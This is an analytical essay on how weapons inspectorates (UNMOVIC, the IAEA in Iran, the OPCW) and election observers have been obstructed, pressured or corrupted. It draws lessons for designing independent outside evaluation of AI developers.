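In March 1999, a UN panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. UNMOVIC therefore put its headquarters staff on fixed-term UN contracts. It drew other inspectors from a roster of trained people from more than 50 countries and made them UN employees for each assignment. A small share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for the work. UNSCOM had also received this money from 1996, after years of asking governments for donations.

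UNMOVIC bought much of its own equipment, as well as commercial satellite images, which by 2003 could show details 60 centimetres across. It still accepted flights by American and French surveillance aircraft, but could compare their pictures with its own. Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, insisted that governments should give intelligence to the inspectorate and get nothing in return. A small unit received the intelligence.

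These changes had drawbacks. UNMOVIC kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. Few people have worked on producing chemical or biological weapons, and most of them come from a handful of countries, so recruiting from many countries made experts harder to find. Governments had lent UNSCOM some of their best specialists, at least in the early years. UNMOVIC's new recruits received several weeks of training, but that could not replace years of dealing with particular Iraqi sites and officials. Once inspections began, the field teams and the report writers competed for the few experienced people. Governments also had less reason to share their best intelligence, because they received none in return.

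Before inspections resumed, the Washington Institute, an American policy institute, wrote that some Security Council members were trying to placate Iraq by pressing Blix not to assign experienced arms-control staff. It also thought the new structure emphasized supervising the inspectorate's head more than controlling Iraq. But UNMOVIC considered its board of outside commissioners useful because permanent members of the Council could comment there informally.

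UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003. ABC 17 News' *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts* records that Blix told the Council on 14 February that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction, but that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles broke UN rules. These findings were awkward for both Washington and Baghdad. Iraq agreed to destroy the missiles, but the United States still invaded in March. American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. UNMOVIC's reports had been accurate, but its staffing rules were not the only reason it received access, since a large American army was gathering on Iraq's borders.

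### How Iran removed experienced inspectors

Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1974, requires it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors confirm that none has gone into weapons. The inspectors' most sensitive work concerns enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Power stations typically need uranium with less than 5% of that isotope, while weapons need about 90%.

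Unlike Iraq under UNSCOM, Iran can reject individual inspectors through a procedure called designation. The IAEA proposes inspectors by name, and the state accepts or refuses them. The state can also withdraw its acceptance later, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states.

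On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Rafael Grossi (2023) said that Iran had now removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, including people with unique knowledge of enrichment. He condemned the decision but conceded that Iran's agreement with the agency formally allowed it.

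Iran's foreign ministry called the inspectors' exclusion a response to "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to AFP's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Those countries had threatened that week to seek a resolution against Iran. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, later said that the inspectors came from three European countries that had behaved politically. Neither explanation accused the inspectors of misconduct. Grossi replied that it was "extreme and unjustified" to exclude inspectors because of what their governments had said, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023).

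Grossi warned Iran in October that the withdrawals risked impeding inspections, which is the condition for the Board to act. Eslami replied that this had no legal basis. The Board took no action in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*, and did not ask Iran to reverse the decision until June 2024. The procedure is weak because a state need not give a good reason, and it can remove much of the agency's expertise while still admitting enough people for inspections to continue.

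Iraq had tried something similar without any right to. On 13 November 1997 it ordered UNSCOM's American staff to leave. Butler withdrew most of the others too, so that Iraq could not choose its inspectors by nationality. Russia negotiated an agreement within a week, and the full team returned. Refusing to work with a hand-picked team protected UNSCOM's independence, but it left Iraq almost unwatched for eight days. The IAEA instead kept inspecting Iran with its remaining inspectors and could still monitor the enrichment plants.

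An AI law could avoid the worst of this problem by letting a developer object to a named evaluator only for a specific reason, such as the evaluator having recently worked for a competitor. Someone other than the developer would judge whether the reason is good enough.

### Iran after the strikes of 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that Iran enacted a law on 2 July suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions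 were met. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

Some Iranians also threatened Grossi personally. In late June the hardline newspaper *Kayhan* accused him of spying for Israel and said he should be tried and executed. Iran's ambassador to the UN denied that Grossi was in danger. Austria, where the IAEA has its headquarters, put him under police protection. He kept reporting on Iran, whose government had no power to remove him. Other states, however, have removed the head of an inspectorate.

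Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August 2025. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections elsewhere. The IAEA (2025) said in November that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, but Iran still refused them access to the bombed ones. On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day.

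The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped. A June memorandum between the United States and Iran raised hopes that inspections would resume. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported that the agency believed the deal required access, while Iran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final settlement. The agency inspected Bushehr in June and September but has reported no inspections elsewhere since the February attacks. In early December, Eslami said the agency had no inspectors in the country, according to Iranian state outlet Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

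The IAEA therefore does not know how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60% in June 2025. Grossi has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, if Iran chose to make them. The agency's standard is to verify such material every month, but it has not done so for almost 18 months. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the first attacks. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing began.

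### Iran's complaints and the agency's answers

Iran mainly argues that it cannot allow normal inspections while under attack. It told the IAEA in February 2026 that they were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). In November its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has offered to adapt its methods to Iran's security concerns. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, has repeatedly said that nobody should attack a nuclear facility, although Iran wanted him to condemn the attackers.

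Iran has kept inspectors away even from facilities that the 2025 attacks missed. Danger is a good reason to delay a visit to a bombed tunnel, but it does not explain the lack of access to these sites. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September 2026 that his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran is also withholding access as leverage in negotiations.

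Iran has also accused the agency of bias, saying that its critical report of May 2025 helped to justify the war. Grossi answered that the report contained little new. Days after the bombing began, he said publicly that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon, which an agency trying to make the case for war would have been unlikely to say.

Iran's third complaint concerns confidential information. After an inspection at the Fordow enrichment plant in May 2025, two inspectors took pages describing its interior to Vienna instead of leaving them at the site. The agency returned the pages within two weeks, called the removal an oversight and said the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. Israel and the United States bombed the plant in June, and Iran withdrew its acceptance of both inspectors in August. The agency called the withdrawal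 unjustified, but its staff had made a real mistake.

The fear of leaks grew when the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) reports that Iran wrote to the IAEA about the offer and asked the agency to keep its work confidential. Journalists saw the agency's confidential report describing this letter on the day member states received it. Any of those states could have leaked it, and the Board usually releases such reports within days. But a report listing where Iran now keeps its uranium would help anyone planning another attack. Iran has not proved that inspectors passed on targeting information. Still, after the misuse of UNSCOM, a government in its position would worry about this even if it had no bomb programme to hide.

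### What kept reports honest

The IAEA's statute forbids its director general and staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any outside source, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The rule cannot stop a government from applying pressure, but inspectors can follow it more easily because the agency employs them directly. UNSCOM's inspectors formally worked for the UN, but their own governments paid their salaries and controlled their next jobs.

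The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published findings that powerful members disliked. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States had cited the alleged attempt in its case for war. This example does not rule out quieter concessions, but it is hard to reconcile with US control of the agency.

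Physical evidence has also helped inspectors. Satellite images from November 2018 onward showed people scraping and landscaping the ground at Turquzabad, a site that Iran had not declared. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. Iran denied ever storing nuclear material there, but it could not erase the laboratory results.

Iran cannot edit the IAEA's reports. The June 2026 report lists what the agency cannot verify, including the size of the uranium stockpile and whether enrichment has stopped. This keeps readers from mistaking a lack of evidence for a clean result. An AI evaluator whose contract lets the developer redact its reports might be unable to publish such a list.

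### What kept inspectors on site

None of these safeguards can open a gate. The IAEA has other protections for that purpose, and both countries found ways around them.

States that accept inspections agree to give inspectors immunity from prosecution for what they say or do in their official work. Iraq made a similar promise to UNSCOM in May 1991. That June, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying nuclear equipment, and in 1997 an Iraqi officer manhandled an inspector aboard a UN helicopter. In 2019 Iran briefly prevented an IAEA inspector from leaving the country, saying that she had set off an explosives alarm at the Natanz enrichment plant. The agency disputed Iran's account and called the detention unacceptable. Immunity gives inspectors a strong legal defence but does not ensure that they can leave the country.

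An optional agreement called the Additional Protocol requires states that join it to issue inspectors multiple-entry visas, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request, so that they cannot block a surprise visit by delaying a visa. Iran never ratified the protocol and stopped applying it in February 2021. Even with a valid visa, an inspector cannot enter a nuclear plant if the guards refuse.

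A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records what happens between visits. Both let an inspection agency send fewer inspectors, but they depend on the state's continued consent. In June 1993, Iraq refused to let UNSCOM install cameras at two missile test stands, then agreed after the Security Council warned it. Iran let the IAEA install cameras in centrifuge workshops in 2023 but withheld the recordings. According to a table published by the IAEA (2023), the agency last verified its online enrichment monitors in June 2022.

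Satellites are harder to obstruct than inspectors. In early 2026, commercial images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency could see the vehicles but not what they carried.

In Iraq, outside pressure did more than any of these protections. In January 1993 Iraq banned UNSCOM's aircraft, then lifted the ban after American, British and French air raids. UNMOVIC concluded that inspections had depended on military, economic and political pressure, particularly from the Security Council's permanent members. But bombing also ended inspections in Iraq in 1998 and interrupted them in Iran in 2025 and 2026. Force helped mainly when Iraq could avoid it by letting inspectors in, and when the states threatening force wanted inspections to continue.

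### When powerful states disagree

The IAEA itself cannot punish a state. If its Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, the Board can report the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

Iraq made use of divisions in the Security Council. On 23 October 1997 the Council threatened it with new sanctions, but five members abstained, including Russia, China and France. Six days later Iraq announced that it would no longer deal with UNSCOM's Americans. The timing does not prove that the abstentions caused the decision, although UNMOVIC also believed that Iraq tried to exploit such splits. The Council later imposed only a travel ban on the officials responsible.

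The UN Security Council was once united against Iran but is now divided. After the IAEA's Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to stop enriching uranium and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. The Board reported Iran again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026).

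The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had tried to get around the veto. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore block continued relief but could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China rejected the move. The automatic penalty took effect when a vote on new sanctions would have failed, but it did not restore access to the bombed sites.

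Criticism of Iran has often been followed by a loss of access.

| Date | Criticism or penalty | What happened to access |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | The Board criticises Iran over undeclared sites | The agency loses its online enrichment monitors |
| September 2023 | Four Western states threaten a resolution | Iran rejects several experienced inspectors |
| November 2025 | The Board demands reports on Iran's uranium | Iran terminates the Cairo agreement |

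Iran had other motives too, especially in 2025, after the war and the return of sanctions. But the agency can still lose the access it needs for its next report because of what it wrote in the last one. AI evaluators that work by invitation face the same risk. That risk would be smaller if refusing access brought a penalty at least as serious as the one for an unfavorable report.

Inspected parties must also gain something from cooperating. Iraq complained that inspectors would always ask for more and that sanctions would continue whatever it did. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, even though the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. This gave Iran less reason to satisfy the inspectors. AI developers may likewise lose interest in outside checks if regulators and customers treat them the same whether or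 not they pass.

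## The chemical weapons inspectorate and attacks on its leadership and findings

In 2002 the United States brought about the dismissal of the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Iran had no such power over the IAEA's leadership. The OPCW, based in The Hague, checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and requires members to destroy any chemical weapons they have. All members can take part in the OPCW's Conference, which appoints the director-general. A 41-member Executive Council supervises the work between sessions.

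### An inspection power that nobody uses

Routine inspections cover sites that a state has declared. For any other site, a member can request a challenge inspection at short notice, and the suspected state may not refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. A member can object to individual inspectors in advance, as Iran did at the IAEA, but not after it has been notified of an inspection.

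The treaty balances this power with detailed rules on managed access. The inspected state may cover equipment, log off computers and remove papers unrelated to chemical weapons. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. It can also keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called the idea "uncharted territory". The likely reasons are political. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, may face a request in return, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because four and a half days gave the accused state long enough to clean up. The OPCW cannot start a challenge inspection itself. An AI law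 could avoid this weakness by letting the verification body order a special inspection on its own evidence.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, members extended it by acclamation to May 2005. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign.

In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, the American ambassador, Mahley (2002), accused Bustani of overspending, hiding the state of the finances and destroying staff morale. Brugger (2002) reports in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* that Washington also accused Bustani of threatening punitive inspections in five countries that had complained to him, and objected to his offering inspectors for the UN's work in Iraq.

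The OPCW could afford only 55% of the inspections planned for that year, and Bustani blamed members for setting the budget too low. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), he said that the external auditor had approved the 2001 accounts and that his critics had rejected an independent inquiry. He believed their real objection was to his independence, including his insistence on equal access for inspectors in every country. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, he recalled that he had also been trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which Washington opposed.

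Bustani's conduct weakened his case. On 5 April he told foreign ministers that he would give no special treatment to the largest contributors. According to Mahley, he privately offered the United States its choice of deputy director-general the same day, hoping to avoid a vote on his future. The offer shows how an agency head without secure tenure can be tempted to trade away the independence he is defending.

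The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget. An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. It had already paid half of the 12 million euros it owed that year, so about a tenth of the budget was at immediate risk. A reserve fund could have covered that for a year, but not a lasting refusal to pay.

The voting rules also affected the outcome. In March the Executive Council rejected an American motion of no confidence in Bustani, with 17 members in favour, 5 against and 18 abstaining. The motion needed two thirds of all 41 members. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, where a motion needed only two thirds of those voting for or against. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani, 7 voted to keep him and 43 abstained. The 48 states were a third of the OPCW's 145 members,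 and the motion would have needed 97 votes under the Council's rule. Sun Journal reports that 15 of the states present could not vote because they were far behind with their dues, while the United States could vote even though it had hinted it would stop paying.

### What the tribunal could repair

Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that his removal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The tribunal rejected this argument in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, and ruled the dismissal unlawful. It held that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that a power to end it at will would leave officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only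 after a fair hearing before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had no such hearing, and the Conference's stated reason, a "lack of confidence" in him, was extremely vague.

The judges awarded him his pay up to May 2005, 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 euros in costs. They also gave heads of other organisations a precedent to cite. But they did not decide whether he had managed the OPCW badly.

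The ruling also did not reinstate him, which he had not asked it to do. Members had already chosen a successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, in July 2002 (Gordon, 2002, *New OPCW Head Appointed*). If Washington's motive was Iraq, the judgment came too late to affect its plans, since the invasion had begun four months earlier. The OPCW had to pay the damages, so the state that had applied the pressure paid at most its usual share.

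A better rule would require a hearing before members vote to remove the inspectorate's head. An independent panel would examine specific charges. Until the panel reported, the head would stay in post or, in a serious case, hand over temporarily to a deputy. Members could still remove an incompetent or corrupt head, but they would have to show why.

### Inspectors under fire in Syria

In 2013 a nerve agent attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and snipers fired on a UN team on its way to investigate. Syria joined the convention later that year. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to examine allegations of further chemical attacks. That May, a roadside bomb struck one of its convoys, and gunmen attacked the team and briefly held some of its members.

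Such violence also limits the evidence inspectors can collect. The Fact-Finding Mission did not visit Khan Shaykhun, where a sarin attack killed dozens of people in April 2017, because the area was too dangerous. It relied partly on samples that others had collected. Russia, the Syrian government's main ally, then challenged the findings because inspectors had not controlled the samples from the start.

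An attack on 7 April 2018 killed about 43 people in Douma, another town near Damascus. Government forces took control of the town within days. Inspectors arrived in Damascus in mid-April, but Syrian and Russian officials told them that security problems remained, and Syria offered to bring witnesses to the capital instead. A UN security team scouting the sites came under fire. The inspectors entered Douma on 21 April, two weeks after the attack, and never examined the bodies.

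The gunfire shows that the danger was real, but outsiders could not tell whether anyone had altered the site during the delay. Inspectors can reduce the damage from a delay by asking for immediate video of the site and comparing it with what they later find. They also need to control evidence after the visit. In Douma, the inspectors left two gas cylinders, the most important objects at the scene, in Syrian custody. Syria moved them to another site without the OPCW's consent and reported in 2021 that an air strike there had destroyed both.

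### Who may name the attacker

The Fact-Finding Mission could say whether an attack had taken place but not who was responsible. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW investigation to identify the perpetrators. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In October 2017 they blamed the government for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia called their methods flawed and vetoed three attempts in less than a month to extend their mandate, which expired that November.

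No state has a veto in the OPCW's Conference. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, and the OPCW formed the Investigation and Identification Team. In 2020 the team held Syrian forces responsible for attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes this as the first time the OPCW's secretariat had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The Conference suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

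Moving the work to the OPCW meant that one state could no longer veto it. But the voting rule that allowed the move was also used to remove Bustani, so a determined coalition can use it against the inspectorate. Members could keep the ordinary rule for starting investigations and require a higher majority to dismiss the people who run them.

Inspectors' access in Syria improved after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) reports that Assad had declared 26 locations, while the OPCW has since heard of more than 100 others. Its teams have visited over 20 of these. The new authorities have also handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents, which may let investigators check the OPCW's earlier findings, including those on Douma. OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights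 in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September.

### Spying on the inspectorate

On 13 April 2018, while the Douma team was on its way to Syria, Dutch military intelligence stopped an operation by Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, against the OPCW's headquarters. British and other Dutch services helped, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. Four Russian officers had entered the Netherlands on diplomatic passports and parked a hired car at the hotel next door, according to HSToday. The car held equipment that could break into wifi networks. Russia denied the accusations.

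The OPCW was also investigating the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia. The day after the Dutch operation, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted from a confidential laboratory report on the case. He said the laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating chemical that Western armies had once held, and suggested it had poisoned the Skripals. The OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it had sent to test the laboratory's accuracy. Nobody has shown that Lavrov's information came from hacking, but the episode illustrates how an accurate detail from a confidential report can mislead people who cannot see the rest.

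A state that reads an inspectorate's messages could also identify witnesses, learn which site inspectors will visit next or prepare its reply to a report. The OPCW depended on its host country to catch the officers. An AI evaluator has no such protection by default, so it would need to store sensitive findings offline and arrange help from a security service in advance.

### The Douma dissent

The OPCW's final report on Douma, published in March 2019, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two inspectors disputed how the OPCW had reached this conclusion.

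Ian Henderson, who had helped examine the cylinders, thought they were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack. In a statement summarised in a United Nations document (2020), he said that by July 2018 the team had "serious misgivings" that a chemical attack had occurred. Brendan Whelan, the main author of an early draft, objected that the final report omitted the opinion of German military toxicologists. According to Maté (2026), a journalist who supports the dissenters, the toxicologists had said that the victims' rapid collapse and foaming at the mouth did not fit chlorine poisoning. Whelan (2026) also says that levels of some chlorinated chemicals at the scene were no higher than in the natural environment.

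A website published Henderson's assessment in May 2019, and the OPCW opened an inquiry into the leak. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concludes that Henderson and Whelan seriously breached confidentiality, but finds too little evidence to show that either sent the document to the website. The investigators said that Henderson had played a minor supporting role in the team's work and had given university professors a drive containing highly protected files. Whelan had stayed at the command post in Damascus because he lacked the training for field work. He had agreed in writing to the interim report and had left in August 2018, before the team did most of its analysis.

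These findings are good reasons to give the dissenters' conclusions less weight, but they do not answer the scientific objections, because the inquiry was about confidentiality. Fernando Arias, the director-general of the organisation whose report was under attack, had appointed the outside investigators and put his own deputy in charge.

After re-examining the facts, the Investigation and Identification Team concluded in January 2023 that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders (Xavier, *OPCW Report Finds Syrian Regime Responsible For Deadly 2018 Chemical Weapons Attack*). A toxicologist told the team that the victims' symptoms were, overall, consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that the toxicologist considered only selected witness accounts and did not address the foaming visible in videos. Even so, the OPCW's conclusion has more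 support than the theory of a staged attack. It draws on evidence gathered after Whelan left, and on independent specialists in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy.

The OPCW still handled the disagreement badly. Whelan wrote to Arias in March and April 2019. He says the reply he received in June did not address his objections and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. When he later approached former colleagues, Arias's chief of staff told them "to not engage with this person".

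Whelan challenged his punishment, which included a ban on working for the OPCW again, before the tribunal that had ruled for Bustani. Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated* reports that the judges found the OPCW had not properly told him the charges. They set aside the disciplinary decisions and awarded him 20,000 euros in damages. They did not rule on what had happened in Douma, although some of his supporters treated the award as proof of a cover-up. During the case, the OPCW acknowledged that the final report had left out the toxicologists' information. Maté calls this an admission of censorship, but it does not establish why the information was left out.

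### Recording disagreement before it leaks

An inspectorate cannot let staff publish whatever they like, because its files may identify witnesses whom a government could kill. But it can give dissenters a better option than leaking. An inspector could file a signed objection. A reviewer outside the management chain, with access to all the evidence, would have to answer it in writing by a set date. The published report would then describe any serious disagreement that remained and explain why the majority rejected the dissenting view.

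The Douma report could have included a short paragraph saying that some toxicologists doubted that chlorine was involved, and why the team still thought it likely. Russia would surely have quoted the doubts, but it exploited the leaks anyway, and the omission strengthened its accusations. With both the objection and the answer on record, readers could judge a leaked document by its evidence, rather than trust or dismiss it because it had been hidden and then leaked.

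Dissenters should not have a veto, and an inspector who exposes witnesses should still face discipline. Someone who had no part in the disputed report should decide the punishment. AI evaluators could write the same rules into their staff contracts and their agreements with developers, so that a developer's confidentiality clause cannot keep an evaluator's objection out of the record.

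## Election observers: refused entry, bribery and friendly rival missions

Countries that join the Chemical Weapons Convention accept inspections, but most countries have no duty to let in foreign election observers. Observers go where a government invites them, and without official credentials they cannot enter polling stations or watch the count. AI evaluators also work mostly by invitation, so it helps to know why governments that intend to rig an election invite observers who may condemn them, and what they do to those observers afterwards.

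### Why governments that cheat invite observers

*The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (Hyde, 2011) explains why governments invite observers by comparing them to used-car sellers who want to prove that their cars are sound. From the 1960s, and more openly in the 1980s, powerful states began to favour democracies with aid, trade and membership of international organisations, but could not easily tell which new governments were sincere about democracy. Sincere leaders invited observers to prove that they were. Less sincere leaders copied them, because a government that did not invite observers looked as if it had something to hide.

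Foreign observers became an expected part of elections within fifty years. In 1958 the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista asked the United Nations and the Organization of American States (OAS) to observe an election, and both refused, saying they lacked the facilities. By 2006 more than 80% of the world's elections had foreign observers. When Iran refused observers in 2009, President Barack Obama cited their absence as a reason outsiders could not know what had happened at the polls.

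Hyde's "pseudo-democrat" is a government that holds elections but is willing to rig them. If it refuses observers, it is almost certain to be suspected of fraud, but if it invites them, it risks getting caught. Suppose that refusing would cost the government $100 million in aid and that a damning report would cost it $200 million. It does better to invite observers as long as the chance of a damning report is below 50%, and it can lower that chance by hiding its fraud or choosing lenient observers.

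Hyde also argues that the leniency of early observers helped the practice to spread, because governments saw that they might cheat and still be praised. Observers later became stricter, but governments kept inviting them because refusing by then brought penalties. AI evaluators who accept weak terms today might hope to become stricter in the same way. That would depend on somebody penalising developers that refuse evaluation, as Western governments penalised refusals by withholding aid, and it isn't clear who would do this in AI. An invitation is also weak evidence of honesty once nearly everyone issues them, so customers would learn more from the terms of an evaluator's access than from the invitation itself.

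Another political scientist, Judith Kelley, gives campaigners more credit for the spread of election observation. Hyde replies that most of the campaigning came after the Cold War, when observation was already spreading, and that the UN turned down many invitations before 1990. If Hyde is right, rewards for openness will do more than persuasion to get AI developers to admit evaluators.

### Expulsion, late visas and small teams

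In 2000 Zimbabwe barred British observers from its parliamentary election and made the European Union (EU) drop the Kenyans and Nigerians on its team. The EU stayed and reported serious flaws, and groups that Zimbabwe had shut out accused the EU of condoning the restrictions. For the presidential election of March 2002, President Robert Mugabe's government refused observers from six EU countries, including Sweden. Pierre Schori, the Swedish diplomat who led the EU mission, travelled to Harare in February anyway, and the government expelled him. The EU withdrew its observers and imposed sanctions.

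The expulsion did not protect Mugabe from criticism. According to Hyde, the Organization of African Unity called the election free and fair, but the Commonwealth condemned it and suspended Zimbabwe, and a team of parliamentarians from southern Africa also condemned it in their own report. Several donors cut their aid. Mugabe nevertheless remained in power until 2017.

Russia has restricted observers without banning them outright. It belongs to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members promised in 1990 to invite observers to one another's elections. The promise did not specify how many observers could come or when. Before the parliamentary election of December 2007, Russia limited the OSCE's election office, known as ODIHR, to 70 observers, far fewer than in 2003, and delayed their visas. ODIHR cancelled its mission, and it also stayed away from the presidential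 election three months later because of further restrictions.

In 2021 Russia cited the pandemic and limited the OSCE to 60 observers. ODIHR had wanted to send 500 and was allowed 50, in a country with more than 90,000 polling stations. It said that no public health rule required the limit and again cancelled its mission. It is hard to prove that a government using such methods is acting in bad faith, because visas do take time and the pandemic was real. A law requiring AI developers to admit evaluators would need to set minimum numbers and dates, or a developer could comply by admitting two people for a week.

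### Caviar and cash in Azerbaijan

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has an assembly of members of national parliaments, who also observe elections. Azerbaijan joined in 2001 and courted assembly members with caviar, carpets, expensive trips and, in some cases, money.

In October 2013, observers from the assembly and the European Parliament jointly described the process around election day in Azerbaijan's presidential vote as free, fair and transparent. ODIHR's observers, who had been in the country for weeks, reported serious flaws. They rated the count bad or very bad at 58% of the polling stations where they watched it.

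Three former judges investigated the assembly and reported in April 2018. They found strong suspicions that several current and former members had engaged in corrupt conduct in Azerbaijan's favour, and the assembly banned more than a dozen people from its premises for life. The best-documented case involved Luca Volontè, an Italian who had led the assembly's largest political group and received more than €2 million from Azerbaijani sources. Prosecutors linked the money to the defeat in January 2013 of a critical report on Azerbaijan's political prisoners. In January 2021 a court in Milan sentenced Volontè to four years in prison, subject to appeal. In July 2025 a court in Munich gave Eduard Lintner, a former German member, a suspended sentence for bribing another politician on Azerbaijan's behalf.

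These convictions do not prove that the praise of 2013 was bought, but they suggest why parliamentarians are an easier target than professional observers. National parliaments choose them, they visit for only a few days, and a government can befriend them for years between elections. A rule that bans an observed government from funding a mission would not cover payments to individual members. An AI evaluator would likewise need to know about its staff's consulting fees, shares and paid trips, as well as the source of its budget.

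### Prison for local monitors

Domestic election observers can face a harsher penalty than expulsion, because their own government can imprison them. Grigory Melkonyants was co-chair of Golos, the Russian observer group that watched for ballot stuffing in 2011. Police arrested him in August 2023, and in May 2025 a Moscow court sentenced him to five years in prison. The court also barred him from public and civic activity for nine years after his release, according to Meduza's *Moscow court sentences Russian election monitor Grigory Melkonyants to five years* (2025).

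Prosecutors could bring the charge without disputing anything Golos had reported. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian election monitor sentenced to 5 years in prison* (2025) explains that the court convicted him of enabling the work of a European network of election monitors that Russia had declared "undesirable" in 2021. Golos had stopped working with the network after the ban, but investigators insisted that it had continued to.

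In July 2025 Golos announced that it was closing because of its leader's sentence, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian voter rights organisation Golos to shut its doors* (2025) reports. Prosecuting one person ended a national organisation, which fits Dal Bó and colleagues' argument that a threat takes few resources when most of its targets comply. Foreign missions suffer too, because they depend on local monitors who know the country and remain there between elections.

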